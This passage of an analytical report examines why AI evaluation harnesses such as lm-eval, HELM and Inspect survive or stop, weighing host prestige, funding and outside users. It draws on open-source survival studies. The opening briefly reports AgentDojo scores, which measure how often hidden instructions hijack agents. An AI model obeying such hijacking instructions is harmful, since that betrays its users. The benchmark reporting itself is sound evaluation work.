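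The missing records can matter even when the code works. AgentDojo tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent, and a lower score is better. Qin and Tong calculated its scores in several ways from the same recorded attacks.

| Method | Claude 3.5 | Gemini 2.0 | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 1.1% | 20.8% | 27.2% |
| Conditional on usefulness | 1.3% | 32.0% | 19.7% |

Claude ranks first under both methods, but Gemini and GPT-4o-mini swap places. Discovering this required the individual outcomes. Qin and Tong consider the second method disputed and warn against applying their count to other collections.

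Their criterion is also stricter than anything Arcadia's contract was meant to achieve. The team checked that a new version of a test gave roughly the published score, but a similar score is weak evidence of how the original researchers calculated theirs. HELM's scores are easier to trace because Stanford published every prompt and response. A budget for repairing code may include nothing for preserving results, which is a separate job.

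### Who repairs a registered test

With the register, the maintainers no longer have to review the code of each new test in depth, and their repair work stops growing with the number of tests. At £4,000 a test, a package of 120 would have needed £480,000 a year, and the total would have kept rising. The maintainers are still responsible for those 120 tests, so the register limits their costs but does little to reduce them.

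New tests still need maintenance. Suppose the dataset behind Maya's test moves to a new address a year later. The listing still points to the old commit, so anyone who runs the test gets an error. Maya has to correct the address in her repository and then ask for the listing to point to the new commit. If she has finished her doctorate and taken a job elsewhere, she may never make the fix.

In its 2025 appeal, Arcadia presented Inspect Evals as the alternative to "unmaintained research code from individual repos". The register sends users back to individual repositories, and its rules do not require authors to promise to maintain their code. The record of student-built code gives little reason to expect that they will. Chu and colleagues found that only half of the safety benchmarks whose code they tried to run worked without repairs.

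Helm's example is only partly reassuring, because a company that wants customers to install its software has a commercial reason to keep the installation recipe working, while someone who creates a benchmark has usually had most of the benefit from it once the paper is out.

Registered tests should still last better than the code in that study. They all use Inspect, so if a connection to a model provider breaks, Inspect's developers can fix it for every test at once. Each test has its own installation, so its author can protect it from a change like `datasets` 4.0.0 by recording the exact version of every library. That protection weakens over time, because testing a new model may require a newer version of Inspect that conflicts with the old libraries. A fixed commit also doesn't help if a dataset disappears.

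Users now have more checking to do. A large institute can inspect a registered test before relying on it, as some staff in London and Washington already did with the shared package, but a student or a small organisation is more likely to take the listing as a recommendation. The planned quality information would help if somebody keeps it up to date.

Someone else can take over a test when its author stops maintaining it. The repository address in a register listing can be changed, so a volunteer could copy Maya's code, repair it and ask the maintainers to link to the copy. The central team could adopt the most important tests in the same way if it had the staff. The register is only about seven months old, so it is too early to know how often authors will stop maintaining their tests or whether anyone will replace them.

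## How far host and funding explain which harnesses lasted

No single explanation fits all these histories. HELM had Stanford's famous name and a salaried engineer, but its development ended after three and a half years. The harness that EleutherAI's volunteers started without either advantage was still gaining features in its sixth year.

The table compares eleven projects. Active development runs from the public release (or the start of the repository, if the release date is unclear) to the end of development or the latest known activity.

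| Project | Host | Money for upkeep | Paid maintainers | Changes of maintainer survived | Host's own need | Active development |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| lm-eval | EleutherAI | Probably the host's general income and other employers | Probably some | Four | Testing the models it trained | August 2020 to May 2026 or later, 5.7 years |
| HELM | Stanford CRFM | Probably the host's research income | One engineer | One | Papers and leaderboards | November 2022 to June 2026, 3.5 years, then maintenance mode |
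| Inspect | UK AISI, now with Meridian Labs | Probably the institute's budget; Meridian's income unknown | Probably several | None, as its creator still leads it | Nearly all its automated evaluations | May 2024 to late 2026, 2.6 years, still active |
| Inspect Evals | Arcadia Impact, then Generality Labs | Government contract and donors; now unknown | 1.2 to 3 FTE in 2025 | One change of organisation | Main user is UK AISI, not the host | November 2024 to November 2026, 2 years, still active |
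| jiant | New York University lab | None known after the research | One developer had university support | Unclear | Its own research, until methods changed | 2018 to October 2021, about 3 years, ended by notice |
| MMLU code | A doctoral student at Berkeley | None known | None known | None | One paper | September 2020 to May 2023, 2.7 years, dormant |
| AlpacaEval | Stanford lab | None known | None known | None | Unclear | May 2023 to December 2024, 1.6 years, rankings frozen |
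| EvalPlus | University of Illinois group | None known | None known | None known | Unclear | 2023 to August 2025 or later, about 2 years |
| Chatbot Arena | Berkeley and LMSYS, then its own company | Gifts, then investors and customers | Yes, as a company | None known | It is the company's main product | May 2023 to October 2026 or later, 3.4 years |
| SWE-bench | Group at Stanford and Princeton | Gifts and grants, with unknown terms | Unknown | None known | Testing its own agents | March 2024 or earlier to May 2026 or later, at least 2.2 years |
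| MTEB | No single host | None known | None known | One change of team | No single host | 2022 to 2025 or later, about 3 years |

The funding entries are the least reliable. Only Inspect Evals has a published budget for upkeep. "Probably" marks an inference, mostly from where the maintainers worked, and "none known" means only that there is no public record of funding.

### Prestige and organisational backing

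HELM and lm-eval are the best pair for testing whether a host's prestige helps a harness last, because both are general harnesses and their repositories began fifteen months apart. Stanford's prestige brought HELM fifty authors and access to closed models, which helped at the launch, but it did not bring a second engineer when Yifan Mai was doing most of the work. EleutherAI was less famous, but it found a successor each time an lm-eval maintainer left.

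Robustness Gym, the student-led toolkit backed by Stanford and Salesforce, did not last as long as HELM. In *Sustainability of Open-Source Machine Learning Robustness Assessment Tools*, Owotogbe, Kumara and colleagues (2026) recorded 68 pull requests for it in 2021 and none afterwards. They studied 28 tools that check whether machine learning models withstand altered or hostile inputs, and as of January 2026 only five had received a commit in the previous 180 days. The estimated median time from a tool's first commit to a 180-day gap without commits was 3.4 years, though the paper also gives 2.9. HELM's developers kept adding features for four and a half years after creating its repository, so it outlasted the typical robustness tool.

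A prestigious host therefore doesn't guarantee that a harness will last. Testing whether hosts improve the odds requires a much larger sample. In *Ecosystem-Level Determinants of Sustained Activity in Open-Source Projects*, Valiev, Vasilescu and Herbsleb (2018) followed 46,547 packages from PyPI. They counted a package as dormant if it had averaged less than one commit a month in the year before its latest commit. They fitted a Cox model, which estimates how each factor changes the risk of dormancy while holding the other measured factors constant.

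Malviya Thakur, Milewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Scientific Open-Source Software Is Less Likely to Become Abandoned*, fitted the same kind of model to about 18,000 scientific projects. They left out small and barely active repositories and treated a project as abandoned after six months without a commit.

Both studies report hazard ratios. A ratio of 0.78 means that a project with the factor being studied is 22% less likely to stop in any given period than a similar project without it, and a ratio above 1 means that it is more likely to stop. To make the ratios easier to compare, the last column below shows how many of 100 projects with the factor would still be active when half of similar projects without it have stopped. This number is 100 × 0.5^(hazard ratio).

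| Factor | Sample | Hazard ratio | Still active, of 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repository under an organisation's GitHub account | Python packages | 0.78 | 58 |
| More than 10% of commits from university addresses | Python packages | 0.76 | 59 |
| More than 10% of commits from company and similar addresses | Python packages | 1.15 | 45 |
| A core author with a US government address | Scientific software | 0.86 | 55 |
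| A core author with a US academic address | Scientific software | 1.08 | 47 |
| Project page mentions a paper or funding | Scientific software | 0.90 | 54 |
| General infrastructure, compared with code for one paper | Scientific software | 0.55 | 68 |

The ratios for Python packages apply after a package's first six months. In those first six months, an organisational account was associated with a larger advantage, but university involvement made no significant difference.

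Harnesses with organisational backing therefore last somewhat longer, at least by these measures. But an organisational account is a weak sign of support, since even an informal group can open one, whether or not anyone is paid a salary.

The two studies' findings on universities conflict. They sampled different software and measured involvement differently, and Valiev and colleagues warned that their result might be specific to Python, where many leading projects have academic roots. Two of their interviewees, who had become faculty members during their projects, named three risks for an academic project: students graduate, grants end, and the project may not grow beyond academia. HELM continued after its students left because its engineer stayed.

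The software's purpose mattered more for how long it lasted than who hosted or funded it. Within a 15-year window, code for a single paper survived for an average of 3.9 years, and scientific infrastructure for 7.4 years. lm-eval and the original MMLU code began ten days apart, and they differed in purpose as much as in host.

In the Python study, the number of contributors improved the model's fit about 17 times as much as an organisational account did. Even with every factor included, the model explained only about 17% of the variation, so whether a package lasts depends mostly on things the model leaves out.

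### Steady money and paid maintainers

HELM is the clearest evidence that paying a maintainer isn't enough to make a harness last. Mai's salary probably explains why HELM lasted after its students lost interest in the code, but the salary covered only one person, who also had to build leaderboards for partners.

Inspect and Inspect Evals are useful for examining the role of funding, because the UK AI Security Institute backed and depended on both. In statements that Arcadia Impact collected for its funding appeal, one of the institute's engineers said that bug reports from Inspect Evals users had helped guide the development of Inspect. Another said that the institute's US counterpart had based its version of Cybench, a test of hacking ability, on the one in Inspect Evals.

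The institute's own staff worked on Inspect, but it paid for the upkeep of Inspect Evals through short contracts. A government employee can keep repairing a tool until assigned other work, whereas a contractor's work stops on a fixed date unless the contract is renewed.

Inspect Evals ran short of money in 2025, but donors covered the shortfall and the project continued. The comparison is also imperfect because part of the strain on Inspect Evals came from its growing number of tests, and a better contract would only have postponed that strain.

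Larger studies provide little evidence about funding. Malviya Thakur and colleagues combined mentions of papers and of funding in one variable, so their ratio of 0.90 cannot separate the effect of a grant from that of a publication. The ratio also depends on what a project's page mentions.

*GitHub Sponsors* (2022) cites earlier work in which projects that received donations made more commits for a short time and resolved issues faster. But active and popular projects were also more likely to receive donations, which makes the effect of the donations hard to isolate. *Mapping GitHub Sponsorships* (2026) describes the effects of direct payments to developers as still understudied.

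Research grants also tend to be shorter than the life of the software. The US National Science Foundation generally supports a project for up to five years, according to *Looking at Software Sustainability and Productivity Challenges from NSF* (2015), although software can last for twenty or more. HELM's development lasted just under five years, but no public record shows whether the end of a grant contributed to its closure.

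Developers often attribute a project's failure to problems that money would not have solved. *Why Modern Open Source Projects Fail* (Coelho and Valente, 2017) identified 104 failed projects among the 5,000 most popular on GitHub. The reasons came mainly from a survey of the developers, and also from notices on the projects' pages. Some projects failed for more than one reason.

| Reason for stopping | Projects |
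|---|---|
| A competitor took over | 27 |
| The project was obsolete | 20 |
| The main developer lacked time | 18 |
| The main developer lost interest | 18 |
| The project relied on outdated technology | 14 |
| The code was too hard to maintain | 7 |
| Conflict, legal trouble or acquisition | 6 |

Of the 118 developers who answered the survey, 82 had never received any funding for the project. The survey covered only projects that seemed to have stopped, so it cannot show whether lack of money caused the failures. Developers of healthy projects may have gone without funding just as often.

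Funding can help most directly when maintainers lack time, which caused 18 of the 104 failures. It might also have paid to replace outdated technology, as EleutherAI did when it rebuilt lm-eval. But if people no longer want a tool, paying someone to maintain it only delays its end.

### The host's own need

EleutherAI needed lm-eval to test the models it trained. The UK institute ran its evaluations on Inspect, and if Inspect stopped working, the institute would have to replace it at once or stop much of its testing. Stanford used HELM for papers and leaderboards, which its researchers could finish and then move on to other work.

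Continued need for a harness fits how long the three main ones lasted better than prestige or salaries do. It also fits BigScience's fork of lm-eval, which stopped once there was no next model to test, and jiant, which stopped when researchers no longer needed to fine-tune a model for every task.

A larger study of rescued projects supports this explanation. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) examined 1,932 popular GitHub projects and identified the smallest group of developers whose departure would put each project in serious trouble. In 57% of the projects, that group was one person.

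In 315 projects the whole group of developers left, and 128 of those projects (41%) recovered because somebody new took over, usually just one developer. The true recovery rate is probably lower, because the study excluded projects openly labelled as unmaintained.

Avelino and colleagues then surveyed the rescuers, but only 33 developers replied. Of the 32 who explained why they had stepped in, 17 said they were using the software, and only about four said they were paid to contribute. In this small sample, people who had depended on a project rescued it more often than people paid to contribute to it.

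About 64% of the successful rescues came within a year of the main developers' departure, and another 23% came in the second year. HELM's volunteers are still in their first year. But a burst of new work would not guarantee that the project lasts. In *Beyond the Grave* (2026), a study of 750 scientific repositories, unsustained revivals outnumbered sustained ones by about two to one.

An organisation's need for a harness only partly explains why its own harness lasts, because a competing one can meet the same need. METR and Apollo Research, for example, had both built their own frameworks before turning to Inspect. The UK institute could also drop Inspect if something better appeared.

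### Outside users

Other organisations that build on a harness have a reason to help repair it when its host loses interest. Both survival studies found that projects with more software depending on them were less likely to stop. Very little software depended on HELM. In 2025 Ecosyste.ms listed one package and two repositories that did, and about 2,300 downloads a month of HELM's main package. Nvidia also used HELM, but published a separate version of it.

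lm-eval had Hugging Face, and Inspect has METR, Apollo and the publishers of its extensions. These organisations would lose a good deal of work if the shared code stopped working, while HELM's readers could consult its rankings without ever installing the software.

AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena are the two most similar student-built projects. Doctoral students at well-known universities started both in May 2023, and both ranked models by which answers a judge preferred. AlpacaEval's rankings stopped changing in December 2024, and four months later Arena's founders announced their company.

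The contrast between Arena and AlpacaEval is weak evidence for the value of a host. AI companies were already using Arena before it had a host, while AlpacaEval's ranking was losing its value. Demand attracted the host, which probably then helped to keep the founders working on Arena.

Nor did the company's money revive FastChat, the code behind the original site, because the investors were paying for the website and its voters.

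Harnesses didn't need a new host to last, either. EvalPlus was still changing in August 2025 and had no known new host. SWE-bench stayed with its research group, and users who worked for several different organisations took over MTEB.

### Designs that make contributing cheap

lm-eval's configuration files and Inspect's extension packages both make contributing easier, and MTEB has a similar advantage. Chung and colleagues explain that its parts are separate, so a contributor can extend one without changing the others. Researchers have produced versions for chemistry, for German and for models that handle images as well as text.

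But HELM also attracted many contributors, and their tests gave Mai more to maintain. A design that makes tests easy to add can bring in contributors much faster than maintainers.

Coelho and Valente also compared the failed projects with others on GitHub. Of the failed projects, 16% had written guidelines for contributors, against 32% of a random sample and 72% of the most popular projects. Automatic testing of proposed changes was also less common, at 27% of the failed projects, 45% of the random sample and 68% of the most popular. Guidelines and tests may help a project survive, but maintainers also write them when many people want to contribute, so a project's success could also lead to guidelines and tests.

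The main benefit of making it easy to contribute may come later, when a maintainer leaves. In the study by Avelino and colleagues, past contributors alone rescued 52% of the projects that recovered. EleutherAI likewise found lm-eval's current maintainer, Baber Abbasi, among people already working on the harness.

A contributor also needs permission to take over. Five of the rescuers said that lack of access to the main repository was a barrier, and twelve said that friendly, active owners had helped them. A host can easily give a promising contributor that access.

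### What eleven cases cannot show

The most basic problem is that there are only three main cases, the institution-backed harnesses, and they differ in prestige, funding, how much their hosts needed them, outside users and design. lm-eval and Inspect were essential to their hosts' work, had committed outside users and were easy to extend. HELM was weaker on at least the first two. Three cases are too few to show which difference mattered most, or whether losing one particular engineer would have ended any of the harnesses.

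Their ages also differ:

- HELM: 17 November 2022 to 1 June 2026 = 3 years and 6½ months
- Inspect: May 2024 to 5 December 2026 = about 2 years and 7 months

Inspect is almost a year younger than HELM was when HELM's active development stopped, and it will not reach that age until late 2027. If age is counted from the creation of the repository instead, HELM reached four and a half years and Inspect is just over three years old. Of the three harnesses, only lm-eval has outlasted HELM.

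HELM also looked healthy in June 2025, when it was as old as Inspect is now. Mai released version 0.5.6 that month, and outside partners were about to support new leaderboards. Anyone comparing the projects then might have concluded that a university with a paid engineer was a reliable host.

Age also distorts the count of handovers. lm-eval has survived four changes of maintainer partly because it has existed long enough to need them. Inspect has had no handovers because J.J. Allaire still leads it, which may be a strength for now, but whether the project can replace him is untested.

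Hosts and funders also choose what to support, and they prefer projects that are already succeeding. Hugging Face built its leaderboard on a harness that people already used, and Arena's investors came in after it had collected millions of votes. If backed projects last longer, that is partly because backers picked the ones most likely to last. The survival models can adjust for contributors and activity, but not for everything a funder notices.

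Failed harnesses are easy to miss. Outsiders know about Apollo's old framework mainly because Apollo explained why it was replaced. Other organisations have presumably dropped internal harnesses without publishing anything, and leaving these out makes institutional backing look more effective than it is. Student code that disappeared before anyone cited it is also missing, which biases the comparison the other way by making student harnesses look longer-lasting than they are.

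The large studies measure survival by whether people are still changing a project's code, but a living benchmark can end well before those changes stop. HELM's last known change was around the beginning of September 2026, so a study with a six-month inactivity limit would still count it as active in December.

Closer reading does not always reveal why a project stopped. *Beyond the Grave* could not determine the cause for 52.5% of the projects it could classify. The end of HELM's development is also largely unexplained.

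### The case for institutions

The best argument for institutions is that they can give somebody the time and the duty to do work that volunteers seldom finish because it is large and brings little credit. Examples include rebuilding lm-eval and converting Inspect Evals' tests after the `datasets` 4.0.0 breakage.

The table is consistent with this. Of the four student-built projects without a later host or an expanding research programme, three had stopped or been frozen by the end of 2024. None of the four is known to have had more than about three years of active development, while HELM and lm-eval both did.

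A host's departure can also discourage people it never paid. In *Anchor Sponsor Firms in Open Source Software Ecosystems*, Németh and Wachs (2025) used data on nearly 30,000 developers and 40,000 projects to study the effects of Mozilla's layoffs of many developers who worked on the programming language Rust.

Weekly commits across Rust projects immediately fell by an estimated 9%, and growth slowed afterwards. Yet developers with Mozilla email addresses had made only 1.1% of the commits in the first half of 2020. Former Mozilla staff and their close collaborators mostly kept contributing. Newcomers and developers with weaker ties to Mozilla were the most discouraged, probably because they had taken its support as a sign that Rust would last.

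This is better evidence than a comparison of projects with and without hosts, because Mozilla cut the jobs abruptly while under financial pressure. Rust was popular and growing, so a decline in the project cannot explain Mozilla's departure. The finding suggests that if the UK institute left Inspect, the core developers might continue while fewer new people joined. But Rust is much larger than any evaluation harness, and losing one engineer would matter far more to a project like HELM.

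### The case against

HELM is the obvious counterexample, but there are others. The Allen Institute for AI dropped AllenNLP despite having paid staff, and METR is winding down a tool it built for its own work. An institution that can pay for maintenance may still decide that its money or staff would be more useful elsewhere. That decision may be sensible, even if users then have to look for a replacement.

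Company involvement had the least favourable result among Valiev and colleagues' measures of organisational support. The maintainers they interviewed said that companies bring resources but may withdraw them or push a project towards their own priorities. *Systematic Literature Review of Commercial Participation in Open Source Software* (2024) similarly reports that companies help projects grow but can make them less open to everyone else.

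People without permanent positions can also build software that lasts. Schultheiss, Münch and colleagues (2011), in *Persistence and Availability of Web Services in Computational Biology*, checked 927 online research tools published between 2003 and 2009. They found 72% still at their original addresses and 9% completely gone, but could confirm only that 45% worked. Of the 274 researchers who answered their survey, 78% said that students and researchers without permanent positions had done all the development.

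The people involved may matter more than the organisation that employs them. *How Early Participation Determines Long-Term Sustained Activity in GitHub Projects* (2023) used the first three months of activity in 290,255 projects to predict which would stay active. Projects were more likely to stay active when early participants had started open-source projects before and worked steadily on the new one. Allaire had both qualities before joining the UK institute, so Inspect might have done well under another host.

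The institute still mattered, because it gave Allaire a place to build Inspect and colleagues who needed it every day. A host may help most by bringing such people together and keeping more than one of them. Stanford kept one engineer on HELM for years, and its record would be stronger evidence that institutions help harnesses last if it had also kept a second.
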